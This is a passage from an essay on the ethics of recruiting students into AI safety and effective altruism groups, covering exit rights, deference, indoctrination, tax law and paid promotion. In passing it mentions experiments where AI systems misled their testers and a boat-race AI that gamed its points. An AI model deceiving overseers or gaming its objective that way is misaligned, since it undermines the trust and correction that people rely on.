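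McCurdy does say that she means people who reason carefully, but in a few hours a week, enthusiasm is much easier to see than careful reasoning. *Potential pitfalls* deals with this better. Its ideal organizers notice who engages substantively with the ideas and don't pressure anyone to adopt particular views or paths. The people they notice could include a student who thinks the ideas are wrong. An organizer with ten hours for one-on-one meetings might set aside three for the people who argued most.

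Letting people leave freely can also make things worse for those who stay. If doubters leave each term, the remaining members agree with one another more and more, and the next newcomer who objects faces a more united group. So a group that wants to avoid pressure has to make it easy to disagree and stay, as well as easy to leave.

### What a right to leave would involve

People who left describe different losses. Dave expected to keep spending time with Columbia's organizers, whom he liked, and didn't rule out coming back to EA. Another former organizer, commenting on his post, had helped restart a group at a different university and was now "basically fully estranged" from it, which hurt because the company had been good. This person felt that members who prioritized AI safety got more recognition and better connections, and was sure that CEA would have provided funding to someone who lied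 about sharing that priority. McCurdy's description of CEA's screening doesn't suggest such a rule, but believing it exists can still put people off.

Both of them minded the consequences of disagreeing while they were still members. Neither mentions anyone trying to stop them leaving or pestering them afterwards. People who write publicly about leaving may not be typical, and surveys of former members would be a better guide. But these two accounts suggest that a rule about exit should also apply to people who don't leave for good. Hawking's friend might have joined if she had known she could come to the talks and ignore the rest.

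A usable rule would start by giving people a clear way to decline. Organizers can state in an invitation to a retreat or a career call that they will treat no reply as a no, and that refusing won't affect the student's place on the course. A student at a retreat far from home, on a ticket someone else bought, isn't very free to leave. If someone wants to leave such a retreat early, the organizers should pay to change the return ticket without asking why.

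Limiting contact to "a few times" is too vague, and it treats a student who has gone quiet like one who has said no. A plain refusal should end all recruiting messages at once, including those from other organizers who share the contact list. If a student doesn't reply, two messages seem enough. McCurdy is right that some people are busy and come back later, but they can find the group again without more reminders. No rule can or should stop friends from talking to each other, but an organizer who is also a friend should not use those conversations to recruit.

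The group should also delete its records on anyone who asks, including ratings, notes of private conversations and copies sent to other organizations. It will have to keep the person's name and address on a do-not-contact list, or next year's organizers will write to them again. Most students don't know that the notes exist, so the group has to tell them.

Nobody should lose support they were promised for changing their mind. A student with a place at a conference should still be able to go after announcing that AI risk is overblown. Someone who stops organizing can't expect a salary for work they no longer do, but they should be paid for the weeks they completed. McCurdy said in 2023 that CEA held back part of its stipends until the end of the semester to check that organizers had done what it required, so an organizer who resigned over doubts in week ten could have been owed money for work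 already done.

None of CEA's advice goes this far, but one religious code comes close in its rules on contacting people. The Inter Faith Network's *Building Good Relations with People of Different Faiths and Beliefs* (1993) was a British agreement among religious bodies, some of which wanted to convert people. It accepts that they will try, and asks them to show self-restraint. They must respect "another person's expressed wish to be left alone" and the right to disagree, avoid manipulation and "improper inducements", and not exploit people in vulnerable situations. They should also be straightforward about their intentions.

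The code's rule about being left alone is better than CEA's because the person being recruited decides when it applies. The code is weaker on everything that happens after someone joins. It doesn't mention records, promised support or what happens to a body that breaks it. All the network's members subscribed to the code, and the University of Warwick's *Chaplaincy Multifaith Statement* (2019) adapted it for a campus, but the network dissolved in January 2025.

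American evangelists have a code closer to an AI safety group's situation, since it covers students recruiting other students. InterVarsity's *A Code of Ethics for Christian Witness*, which the campus ministry's leaders affirmed in 1989, rejects appeals that "bypass a person's critical faculties" or play on psychological weaknesses, and affirms everyone's right to look at other opinions and choose a different belief. It grew out of a project that included Jews, Catholics and agnostics and was sponsored by a cult-monitoring organization. An earlier version, ICSA's *A Code of Ethics for the Christian Evangelist*, left a large loophole by allowing that bandwagon appeals and "card-stacking" (presenting only the favorable evidence) could be ethical depending on how people used them. InterVarsity's version drops that passage.

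InterVarsity recommends showing the code to university administrators who are worried about cults, and some of its campus groups have attached it to their constitutions. An AI safety group could do the same with a rule about letting people leave. A student who kept getting messages after saying no could then complain to the university instead of to the organizer sending them.

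## Helping people reach their own view

A student can end up with an opinion that isn't really her own even if nobody pressures her. Suppose Maya, Tom and Ruth all finish a reading course believing that advanced AI might deceive the people who oversee it. Maya has read about experiments in which AI systems misled their testers, and has thought about other explanations for the results. Tom couldn't follow the experiments, but he says openly that he is trusting a researcher who works on them. Ruth thinks she has considered the question, but mostly she has heard the same answer from everyone in the room for eight weeks.

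All three would probably give the same answer on a survey. But Maya would reconsider if someone found a flaw in the experiments, and Tom would reconsider if the researcher had second thoughts. Ruth would probably keep her opinion until she had different friends.

Some people do notice that their own opinion differs from their group's. In the discussion under *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, the post about Columbia's EA group, a commenter recalled a fairly new member of another group who said they "should" believe that AI safety was the top cause. When the commenter asked what their priority actually was, the member said mental health.

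### Relying on experts honestly

No newcomer can do what Maya did on every question. Whether AI is dangerous enough to justify a career change depends partly on how neural networks learn, how quickly chips improve and what governments will do. A commenter on *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* wrote that a good deal of deference is unavoidable, since even very clever people don't have time to form careful views on everything important. Even a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks may take forecasts of computing power entirely on trust.

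Honest deference means saying whom you rely on, what you rely on them for, and who disagrees. Tom might say that he can't judge whether we can learn much about more powerful systems from the experiments, that he is relying on one researcher's opinion, and that other researchers doubt it. He can still judge some things for himself. Even if he takes the danger on trust, he can see that the danger alone doesn't mean he should drop out in May.

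Dave, who wrote the Columbia post, thought few members would dare to admit that they had taken their priorities from an organization such as 80,000 Hours, because people in EA pride themselves on working out priorities. So praising independent thought can just teach people to hide their deference. Organizers could make deference easier to admit by admitting their own first, since many of them aren't experts in machine learning either.

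It is hard to know which experts to trust. People who think the risk is negligible rarely spend their careers studying it, so AI safety researchers are a skewed sample. Researchers at AI companies may have a financial reason to play the risk down. Surveys of the whole field avoid some of this bias, and organizers like to quote them. But a commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* thought the probabilities in these surveys meant very little. In the commenter's view, most machine learning researchers will give a number when asked without having an estimate in mind, which would make the low numbers as unreliable as the high ones.

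Suppose 10% of researchers think AI could cause human extinction. An organizer who mentions only those researchers might argue that extinction would be so bad that even a minority's warning deserves attention. This is a good argument for looking into the danger, just as a city should inspect a bridge if one engineer in ten said it might collapse. But the warning doesn't show who is right, and a student considering a career in AI safety would want to hear from the other 90% too.

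### What organizers have reason to care about

An organizer who wants more people working on AI safety has more reason to care whether students accept the case for it than why they do. If a flawed argument persuades enough students to fill the advanced course, nothing prompts the organizer to check it. For example, a newcomer may hear that any sufficiently capable AI will inevitably seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. But whether this is inevitable depends on how AI systems come to have goals, which researchers dispute. A recruit who takes the claim as settled may spend years solving the wrong problem, and a machine learning expert who spots the weakness may dismiss everything else the group says.

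William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found EA, discussed these incentives in a comment on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. He had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. His biggest worry about his own beliefs was that he would have "very different views" if he had ended up in a different social environment. He thought it was very hard for one group to work out what is true while trying to change the world. Someone who expects the world to end soon sees a person who disagrees as useless at best and a source of misinformation at worst.

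MacAskill thought local groups could make this worse, because they want to succeed and it is much easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. For example, in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues recently described an outlier year for their group, with at least 15 members placed in AI safety roles. Those members may well have thought carefully, but a student who considered the arguments for a term and sensibly became a civil engineer wouldn't add to the total, and a funder comparing groups would never hear about her.

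MacAskill's worry about his own views is harder to act on. It is a reason to hold one's view less tightly and to spend time with people who don't share it. It doesn't show that people exaggerate the risk from AI, because everyone's opinions depend partly on their surroundings, including those of a professor in a department where it is embarrassing to worry about extinction.

Another commenter suggested a course exercise in which students imagine that EA began separately in 100 countries that couldn't contact one another, and guess how similar the movements' priorities would be. A student who expects the priorities to differ widely has admitted that the consensus around her is partly an accident, though her guess isn't evidence of anything. A member of the CEA team that runs online courses replied that they might add something on deference and groupthink, but suspected that much of the problem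 came from how people treat one another in discussions, which a new syllabus wouldn't change.

Newcomers may also defer to a consensus that doesn't exist. MacAskill wrote that EA's core researchers are often much less certain than "the vibe" suggests, and that most at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford were skeptical of existential risk from AI. Organizers could correct this impression with little effort by showing students survey results from the movement at the end of a course, as one commenter proposed.

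### Changing how groups discuss the arguments

Organizers have suggested several changes to discussions, including doing the reading during the meeting. Students often skim a text at home, get lost and come away believing its conclusion anyway. Reading together leaves less time to talk, but people will have read the text they are discussing.

Facilitators can also open by asking someone to summarize the argument, and then ask for the best case for and against it. This is probably the most useful change, because Ruth would struggle with it and Maya wouldn't. Some professionals might struggle too. A commenter on the Columbia post had asked a few people working on AI for the strongest arguments against longtermism, and none had much of an answer. The commenter allowed that this might be like asking someone to argue against gravity, but longtermism, unlike gravity, has serious critics.

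Facilitators should invite disagreement, though they don't have to agree with every objection. In Dave's admittedly exaggerated account of a fellowship, the facilitator responds to any criticism of EA by lecturing for a few minutes in EA's defense. It would help if the facilitator let another student try to answer first.

Another suggestion is that organizers shouldn't try to persuade people in conversations. Even an organizer who thinks AI may kill everyone can hope that students will agree and still judge the session by whether they understood the arguments. Philosophy lecturers have strong opinions too, and most of them manage to teach the other side. It's fine to help students who are already keen to apply for jobs or courses.

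Workshops on reasoning could backfire if they mainly encourage students to act on surprising ideas, since someone who can't yet tell a good argument from a bad one is safer being slow to act. Contact with machine learning researchers outside AI safety is more likely to help. An organizer who can't get to a conference could still ask a machine learning lecturer at their university whether current AI systems have the property that an argument assumes.

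The arguments could be better. Many organizers now prefer examples from real systems to older, more abstract reasoning. One well-known example is an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but went in circles collecting points instead. This shows that an AI can pursue the wrong goal, but it takes many more steps to reach the conclusion that AI could cause human extinction. Organizers should write out the whole argument and check each step, whether or not there is a good video to illustrate it.

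Not everyone needs to work out their own view of AI risk. A security engineer can protect an AI company's computers without a theory of why AI might be dangerous, and a student who keeps examining arguments may end up confused and do nothing. But people who choose their own research projects have to know what problem they are trying to solve.

### Too timid or too sure?

Some people think the trouble with AI safety outreach is too much hedging. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* urges people, particularly those who work in policy, to say what they really believe about the danger "loudly and often". It argues that listeners are good at picking up social cues, so they will dismiss the belief if the speaker seems ashamed of it and are more likely to take the threat seriously if the speaker treats it as obvious and serious.

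This may well work, but part of the effect comes from the speaker's manner rather than the reasons given. Ruth got her opinion in much the same way. But an embarrassed mumble is also a social cue, and it misleads listeners if the speaker is quite sure. Speakers can avoid both problems by saying plainly what they think and how confident they are, while making clear that their view isn't obvious and that plenty of informed people disagree. If they act as though it were obvious, a listener who doesn't see why may be too embarrassed to ask.

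*EA and AI Safety's Humility Problem* makes the opposite complaint, that many people in EA are too confident in conclusions they have reasoned to from their own narrow experience, and that this helps make the movement look like a cult. Both complaints can apply to the same person, since an organizer who is too sure that AI will kill everyone may also be too shy to tell students so.

### Plz Don't Kill Us

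Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a month-long event of the same name. In July 2026, nearly 60 people who made short videos, or wanted to, moved into Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that is now a gathering place for the rationalists. The rationalists are a community devoted to clear reasoning that has long worried about AI. The blogger Aella and Ronny Fernandez, who works at Lighthaven, ran the event, and MIRI, the AI safety nonprofit, paid part of the cost.

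Fellows lived there rent-free and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds by 11:59 pm every day or leave. The video could be about anything, as long as it wasn't "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you'd defile a cow* reports that the program also offered a $2,000 stipend, and that people online suspected hidden conditions and accused the program of being a cult before it began.

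The Frame Fellowship had set a quota for AI content, but these organizers worked hard to convince fellows that they didn't have to post about AI at all. "It's really hard to run a fellowship that's not an indoctrination camp," Fernandez told Transformer, adding that anyone who doesn't try hard to avoid it will end up running one by accident. Many fellows chose other subjects. The most viewed video was a joke about a woman who has texted her ex-boyfriend, and another popular one showed a fellow trying to make salt from his tears.

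Still, the organizers had hopes for the program, and they seemed to see success in fellows like Avalon Warren, who had over 1.3 million followers and had mostly posted about hair, makeup and fashion, but was now posting about a security breach involving OpenAI. Keltan, an organizer who works for MIRI, hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising would. He also valued connections with creators who might become famous, because "if we ever need to call on them, then we can." Afterwards he said the program's main contribution was finding overlooked people and getting them to work on "the most important problem". Fellows would almost certainly have noticed which videos would please the organizers.

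Fernandez had also worried about this sort of outreach. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, written before the program began, he describes himself as promoting a "moral panic". He uses the term even for panics that turn out to be justified, because the people who warned about Dungeons & Dragons in the 1980s were also sure they were right. He wants to follow rules he would also want people to follow if their warnings turned out to be wrong. After an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April, Fernandez spent eight hours deciding whether to go ahead.

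He expected the videos to be less careful on average than those from established AI safety groups. He finally decided to go ahead because he saw a tradeoff between care and reach, and thought that putting everything into care was unlikely to be the best choice. He was comfortable with attractive presenters if their looks got people to watch, but not if they made the argument more convincing. This is a reasonable distinction, but the same looks that get people to watch also make the argument more convincing.

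He also argues for the program on the simple grounds that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives, so people should know about it. He thinks complicated objections have to be unusually strong to defeat such a simple argument. But skeptics dispute the premise that the companies are gambling with everyone's lives, and the argument looks simple only to someone who already accepts that premise. People who campaigned against Dungeons & Dragons probably thought their argument about protecting children was simple too.

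### The unpublished conduct policy

Fernandez wrote a conduct policy for the program but declined to share it with Transformer. He said it discourages relationships across power differences, forbids new romances with fellows during the program and requires people to disclose existing ones. Fernandez was dating a fellow, and said the relationship predated the program. The program had no human resources department. When Transformer asked who enforced the policy, Fernandez mentioned a community health lead but didn't name them.

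The policy could also affect what fellows felt free to say. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, Fernandez wrote that it would prohibit incitement to violence and misleading content. He counted plain factual errors as misleading, but his harder cases included a creator expressing an opinion he deeply disagrees with about the public's right to regulate technology. Speaking only for himself, he said he would rather be too tolerant than too strict in such cases. But outsiders can't tell whether the final policy would treat a video calling extinction a myth as misleading. Fernandez told Transformer that he would encourage anyone who felt like making a video against taking existential risk seriously, and publishing the policy would make that easier to believe.

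### Why did nobody argue the other side?

Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos and never saw one that argued against taking existential risk seriously. The reporter may have missed one, since nearly 60 people posting daily for a month would produce up to about 1,800 videos. The article doesn't say how many videos were about existential risk. It would be less surprising for 20 such videos to all take the same side than for 500 to do so.

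Not all the AI videos were hostile to AI. Avisha NessAiver, an experienced science communicator, got more than 6 million views for one that debunked misinformation about data centers' water use, a popular complaint against the industry. The video didn't make an argument about extinction.

Selection probably explains a good deal, since someone who thinks AI extinction is nonsense has little reason to apply for a program called Plz Don't Kill Us. Aella and Fernandez made almost all the admissions decisions, and nearly every fellow who spoke to Transformer had applied because of Aella. The application included an obscene question about a cow, partly so that people who would be shocked by the other fellows could rule themselves out. A few fellows already cared about existential risk and came despite hating short videos. But the organizers chose people with varied politics, and the group included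 an opera singer and a techno-optimist, so the fellows probably didn't all arrive with the same view of AI.

Fernandez raised the possibility of pressure before the reporter did. He said that fellows who think he or Aella is cool will always have some incentive to agree with them. Choosing people who admire the organizers strengthens that incentive. More than a dozen fellows told Transformer that they were having an unusually good time, which is evidence against heavy-handed pressure but only weak evidence against subtler influence, because people easily pick up the opinions of those they enjoy living with.

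Some fellows may simply have heard good arguments. They met AI safety experts, including MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and had a month to question them. But Transformer doesn't mention any visitor who argued that the danger is overblown. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the fellows, criticized the organizers sharply, but mainly for how they communicate. A fellow who hears the best case for one side and only a passing account of the other is in a poor position to weigh the arguments.

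Another, more mundane explanation is that a fellow who doubted the whole thing could post a joke instead, and with a deadline every midnight, few people would choose to spend the evening arguing against their hosts. Because fellows could post about anything, nobody had to pretend to agree, but doubters were also hard to spot.

Selection and this easy way out could account for most of what the reporter saw, even if no one changed their mind. Asking the fellows privately what they believed before and after July would help show whether anyone did. The organizers' website already has an "apply for next time" button. Next time, they could invite a researcher who thinks the fear of extinction is mistaken to stay for a week as a mentor, and offer a prize for the best video arguing that view.

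## Telling education apart from recruitment

Fernandez thought it was hard to run a fellowship that isn't an indoctrination camp. Philosophers of education have struggled to agree on what indoctrination is. Until the early twentieth century, the word simply meant teaching. *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project* (Lang, 2007) links the change to John Dewey and other American school reformers, who objected to implanting ideas in children instead of teaching them to judge for themselves. Since the 1960s, philosophers have mostly argued about whether indoctrination depends on what teachers teach, how they teach it, what they intend, or how it affects their students.

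Suppose a donor funds a ten-week AI safety course because AI safety organizations need staff. The course includes readings by good skeptics, and its facilitators answer questions honestly. Does it still count as education?

Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, describes the view that indoctrination means teaching an ideology, a connected set of values and rigid beliefs about how the world is or should be. By that test, whether an AI safety course indoctrinates depends on the week's topic. A session on how researchers test a model for deception isn't ideological, but one on why reducing extinction risk is the best use of a career comes closer. One problem with the test is that ordinary civics lessons promote democracy, and few people call that indoctrination. The philosopher R.M. Hare also objected that a content test needs someone who already knows which doctrines are right, and in AI safety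 informed people still disagree about that.

The course does better on method. Ben Spiecker writes that indoctrinators hide relevant evidence and ignore critical questions. This course does neither. But Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, whom Ranalli quotes, point out that indoctrinators often teach plenty of arguments, including standard replies to heretics. A handout that lists ten objections to AI risk, each with a rebuttal, is therefore weak evidence that a course isn't indoctrinating its students. Facilitators also have to admit when an objection is good and they have no answer. Callan and Arena add that some victims of indoctrination joined voluntarily, so voluntary enrollment doesn't rule it out.

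Ivan Snook argued that a teacher indoctrinates by intending students to believe something regardless of the evidence. Wanting students to take jobs in the field is different, since medical schools want that too and their anatomy lessons aren't indoctrination. An organizer could imagine that the best student in the group finishes the term with a strong argument that the danger is overblown. The organizer's intention is probably fine if they would be interested in the argument, but it may not be if they would think of her as a lost recruit. However, Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, argued that indoctrination doesn't require intention and that the debate had neglected the learner's experience. An organizer who sincerely wants only to inform people can still leave them unable to question what they heard.

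Outcome theories define indoctrination by its effect on students. According to Ranalli, the main one holds that teaching is indoctrination when it makes people ignore or dismiss relevant challenges to their beliefs. Thomas Green thought indoctrination succeeded when people wrongly believed they were relying on evidence. That describes Ruth, who had picked up her opinion from the others in the room, but not Maya, who had studied the experiments. The same course can therefore indoctrinate one student and educate another. Dismissing a challenge is sometimes harmless, since nobody needs to keep an open mind about whether the Earth is flat. But organizers can't dismiss skeptics about AI risk that way while so many AI researchers are among them.

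A course that exists to fill jobs can be good education by any of these tests, though there is some doubt about its content. The comparison with medical school fails in another respect, because medical students have already decided to become doctors, whereas many people who take an introductory AI safety course are still working out whether the risks are real.

In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Sonia Maria Pavel doubts that any neutral test can work. She argues that every syllabus shapes students in ways they can't assess. A student would practically have to become a philosopher to judge for herself whether Rousseau and Kant are among the most important ones. Pavel thinks people use the word "indoctrination" to avoid arguing about what schools should teach. An organizer who took this seriously would stop claiming to be neutral and explain why the course spends,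 say, four weeks on AI takeover and one on bias. Her argument is less persuasive about plain abuses such as leaving out the best objection to AI risk, which is wrong whatever one calls it.

### The American tax test

The US government has to make a similar distinction because it subsidizes education. A 501(c)(3) organization pays no federal income tax on its surplus, and its donors can deduct their gifts. Under a 1959 regulation, an organization that advocates a view can still count as educational if it gives "a sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for people to form an independent opinion. It doesn't count if its principal function is presenting unsupported opinion.

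In *Big Mama Rag, Inc. v. United States* (1980), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held this wording unconstitutionally vague. *Big Mama Rag* was a feminist newspaper in Colorado that gave away most of its 2,700 monthly copies. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) refused its publisher a tax exemption, at one stage partly because of articles promoting lesbianism. A trial judge upheld the refusal because he found the paper too "doctrinaire" to be full and fair. The appeals court reversed that decision because officials had no clear way to tell which groups were advocates. The IRS's own handbook equated advocacy with being "controversial", and in practice only a few groups outside the political mainstream had faced the test. The judges also asked whether an account could be fair without being full, and who was supposed to decide.

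The court also rejected the government's suggestion that education appeals to the mind and propaganda to the emotions. A bumper sticker with a skull and crossbones and the words "Smoking rots your lungs" teaches as much as one that says smoking is hazardous to your health.

But three years later, in *National Alliance v. United States* (1983), the D.C. Circuit ruled against a publisher. The National Alliance's newsletter called for the violent removal of Black people and Jews from American society. The judges found that it reported crimes and announced conclusions without any reasoning to connect them, so it couldn't be educational under any sensible definition. They added that the harder a claim is to demonstrate, the less assertion and repetition count as education. This is a demanding standard for anyone who teaches forecasts about AI.

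During that case the IRS relied on a four-part "methodology test", which it later published in the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 86-43* (1986). The IRS doesn't judge the viewpoint, only how the organization argues for it. Any of these factors counts against the organization, though the IRS allows for exceptions:

- Viewpoints unsupported by facts make up a significant portion of its communications.
- It distorts the facts it relies on.
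- It makes substantial use of inflammatory and disparaging terms, and bases its conclusions more on strong feelings than on objective evaluation.
- It doesn't aim to develop the audience's understanding, because it ignores their background or training in the subject.

The court in the National Alliance case said that the test reduced the vagueness but left open whether it removed enough of it.

Organizers could use these factors as a checklist even if they never deal with the IRS. The factor about background is easy to overlook. If a group gives first-year students technical papers they can't follow, the students will end up taking the conclusions on trust, as Tom did, even if the group feels rigorous.

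None of the four factors mentions opposing views. A course could spend ten weeks on well-supported arguments for AI risk, assign no skeptical readings, and arguably pass. Reed (2017) argues in *Playing Devil's Advocate* that the IRS also seems to apply an undisclosed factor about opposing views. If so, a one-sided group can't be sure whether it passes. For outreach, it would be simpler to state openly that a course has to cover opposing views.

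The test also does little to distinguish education from recruitment. The regulation counts training people to improve their abilities as education, so preparing them for jobs doesn't disqualify a program. The IRS factors don't include whether students knew that the organizers hoped they would change careers. And the test is for organizations that want an American tax exemption, so it doesn't cover an informal student group in Vancouver.

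### An invitation with an early deadline

In an undated guide for university organizers, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) says to think of outreach "as an invitation, not as persuasion". CEA says organizers should help altruistic students do more good rather than try to convince them that they have to. It also warns against criticizing people's past choices. CEA would rather have a small group of committed students than hundreds with a vague idea of effective altruism.

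The guide also recommends starting outreach the week before classes and ending it two weeks into term, to reach students before they get overwhelmed or join other clubs. Harvard's EA group calls this period "crunch time" and starts outreach the day first-year students move in. CEA suggests that groups with a strong early push consider setting the fellowship deadline within the first two weeks, which "forces people to commit before things get busy".

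Invitations often have deadlines, and a group has to know who is coming before it can arrange discussions. Most student clubs also recruit in the first week. The problem is CEA's reason for the early deadline. By week four a student knows how hard her courses are and which other clubs she likes, so she can better judge whether she has time for a fellowship. With an early deadline, she has to answer before she knows these things. The deadline would also work less well if organizers explained why they set it, so it fails the test Salamon proposed for CFAR.

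The stakes are low, since an introductory fellowship takes a few hours a week and students can stop going. Organizers can follow both pieces of advice if they treat the early sign-up as provisional. They could tell students they're welcome to drop out in week four without explaining why, and hold some places for people who apply later. BlueDot Impact has offered courses monthly since 2025, so someone who misses a deadline doesn't have long to wait. The same kind of deadline puts more pressure on students when a group runs only one fellowship a term.

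### What applicants and funders hear

BlueDot Impact is open with applicants about recruiting. *Technical AI Safety*, the page for its free 30-hour course, says that BlueDot runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course", scouts for high-potential participants during the course, and introduces people to hiring managers. The course is for technical people who want to make AI safe, so most applicants have presumably made up their minds about the problem.

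Funders and prospective staff hear much the same as course applicants. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support* (2024) described a grant of about $5 million for courses that help people increase the impact of their careers. For a later grant of $25.6 million, Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, described BlueDot's mission as building the workforce needed to navigate transformative AI safely. In a recruitment notice on a job board, BlueDot said that its goal "isn't just to educate people". In 2025, it told prospective course specialists that they would find gaps in the field, recruit people to fill them, train those people and place them in jobs. In announcing a program for startup founders, it said it wanted the number of people working full-time on AI safety to grow from about 2,000 to 100,000 by 2030. A course applicant who read all of this would learn more about the scale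 of BlueDot's ambition, but would find nothing that contradicted the course page.

BlueDot Impact is less clear about an applicant's job prospects. On its home page, it says that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. Elsewhere it says that "100s" of the more than 10,000 people it has trained now work on making AI go well, though a quarter of 10,000 is 2,500. The figures may be compatible if "graduates" excludes people who dropped out, if the 25% covers only recent courses, or if "impactful" includes jobs outside AI safety. Someone thinking of leaving a job needs to know which explanation is right, so a school that advertises a placement rate should say whom it counted and what it counted as a placement.

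Student groups describe their courses more gently. MIT AI Alignment calls itself a group of students working to reduce risks from advanced AI. Its *Get Involved* page says that its eight-week fellowship will help people understand "why the field matters", and lists careers among the topics. That wording assumes the field matters, which a skeptical applicant might want to discuss first. Harvard's group, AISST, stated its belief outright in 2025. Its *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online* called reducing catastrophic risks from AI one of the most important problems of our time and invited anyone interested to apply. AI Safety UCI, at the University of California, Irvine, is the plainest about careers, calling its 2026 program a first step in exploring a career in technical AI safety research.

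Organizers are blunter with one another. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, from early 2025, argues that field-building is "on a deadline" because AI may soon make human safety researchers largely obsolete. It recommends prioritizing graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two or three years. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists both writing and teaching a curriculum and matching promising people with mentors as kinds of field-building. None of this is secret, but a first-year student who signs up for free dinners and a reading group probably doesn't know that the organizers may be looking for someone more advanced.

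Lucy and Josh, who founded the AI safety group at the University of British Columbia, hoped that within two years at least four people would be working on AI safety because of it. They were vague about the subject when they advertised the group, using a broad definition of AI safety that included bias and deepfakes as well as extinction. Most people who joined cared about present-day harms, and the result was a "tug-of-war" over what to discuss. The founders now advise groups that care most about catastrophe to start small, establish that focus in the group's culture, and then expand. Stating the focus in the group's advertising would be more honest and probably easier.

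### Should groups copy career clubs?

One proposal would make the career purpose much more obvious. *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* starts with a poster for Columbia's EA group that invited people to scan a code and talk about AI. People applied, but not the talented machine learning students the group wanted. The post argues that ambitious students want to build careers more than they want philosophical discussions. Its model is ML @ Berkeley, a club of about 50 students who work 15 hours a week unpaid and sometimes publish their work. The club admits around 7% of applicants. A group at the University of Southern California had tried a curriculum full of technical projects and attracted 30 students with strong backgrounds.

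This is honest in one respect, because a student who joins to build a career knows that the club is about careers. But it may hide the club's other aim of getting those students to care about extinction. An Oxford organizer worried in the comments that research projects would attract people who mainly wanted to make AI more capable, so Oxford put the projects after an introductory safety course. The reply suggested starting with a training program. It warned that relabeling the existing safety course as research training would be misleading, so the group would have to add real technical content. It also suggested that students' attitudes might change mostly through the social atmosphere, with frequent talk of AI risk at socials and dinners with safety researchers.

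That last suggestion is the worst part of the plan. A student who came for the coding would pick up a view about human extinction from the people at dinner, much as Ruth did, without having signed up to examine it. A career club could avoid this by saying on the application form that it exists to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and by holding a proper session on the arguments for and against that concern, though some strong programmers would go elsewhere.

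### Is it enough to declare the aim?

Many organizers would say that once a group has declared its aim, nobody needs to separate education from recruitment. Philosophers haven't agreed on where the line is, and judges have struggled to apply one. Business schools both teach students and help them find jobs, and students would be annoyed if that help stopped. Applicants to BlueDot's technical course may want introductions to employers more than they want the readings. It would be strange for a provider to teach people about a danger and then refuse to help them work on it.

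There is also some evidence that these courses don't convert people very effectively, though it comes from one small group. At the University of British Columbia, students rated their agreement with a statement that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 after the first session to 3.69 after the last, and the median stayed at 3.5. The true change could be even smaller, because only 16 people answered the second time, compared with 22 the first, and those who had left may have been the least interested.

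The case for separating teaching, selection and funding is that declaring an incentive doesn't remove it. A CFAR donor made this point about staff, and it applies to participants too. Someone who knows that BlueDot is scouting during the course has a reason to sound keen in discussions. She may think she will lose an introduction if she calls the danger exaggerated, even if her facilitator would be impressed. BlueDot also offers career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and enter the field, but none to people who decide that the risk is small and stay where they are.

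Separation would also make the teaching more believable. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared suspicion of AI safety to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Even a fair course can't do much to reduce that suspicion if its teachers also choose whom to fund.

BlueDot already lists separate teams for courses, grants and "talent investing", so it could separate education from recruitment further without much reorganization. Facilitators could keep what people say in discussions to themselves, and participants who want introductions or money could ask for them after the last session. But a facilitator who has spent six weeks with someone may notice ability that a CV doesn't show, and selection without the facilitator's input could favor people from famous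 universities. Participants could still ask their facilitator for a reference, as university students do.

For a technical course whose applicants already want to work on AI safety, declaring the aim is probably enough. Introductory courses have more need to separate teaching from recruitment, because their students are still deciding whether to believe the premise. A student group with four organizers is too small for separate departments, but it can leave career advice until the course is over and ask a lecturer with no stake in the field to choose some of the readings. Funders could require these measures. Open Philanthropy already placed conditions on the student groups it funded, barring them from political activity and lobbying.

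## Which rules were adopted, by whom and in what form

A rule for outreach can be adopted to four degrees. It is proposed when somebody recommends it, as Theo Hawking did when he told organizers to avoid anything many people would find creepy. It is advice when a body gives it to people who are free to ignore it. It is endorsed when named bodies say they accept it, so others can cite that statement to them later. It is enforced when people who break it can lose something, such as a grant, a job or an account on a website.

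The degrees of adoption don't always come in that order. A funder can write a rule that nobody else has endorsed into a grant agreement, and several organizations can endorse a rule without anyone enforcing it. Most of the documents come from EA rather than from AI safety groups, because EA's institutions are older.

### The Intentional Insights dispute

In 2016, a dispute over undisclosed paid promotion involving Intentional Insights led the head of CEA to propose a code for all of EA. Intentional Insights was an organization run by Gleb Tsipursky that promoted EA and rational thinking to a broad audience.

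In *Concerns with Intentional Insights* (2016), Kaufman, Lewis and colleagues documented how people on Tsipursky's payroll praised his posts on his own blog, the EA Forum and the discussion site LessWrong without disclosing that they were paid. He or his organization's account then thanked them as if they were strangers. Some affiliates also gave his self-help book five stars on Amazon. When people criticized his design for an EA T-shirt, he said he had run it past several people but didn't disclose that he paid at least five of them.

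Tsipursky defended the arrangement by saying that the contractors believed in the work and promoted it in their own time. In *Conversation with Gleb of Intentional Insights*, he said that one of them had read the organization's material for a while and volunteered before becoming a contractor. Another gave back $50 of his $300 monthly pay. But Tsipursky expected contractors to volunteer at least two hours for every paid hour, so this promotion was not entirely voluntary. At the hiring platform's minimum of $3 an hour, they would earn $1 for each hour of work.

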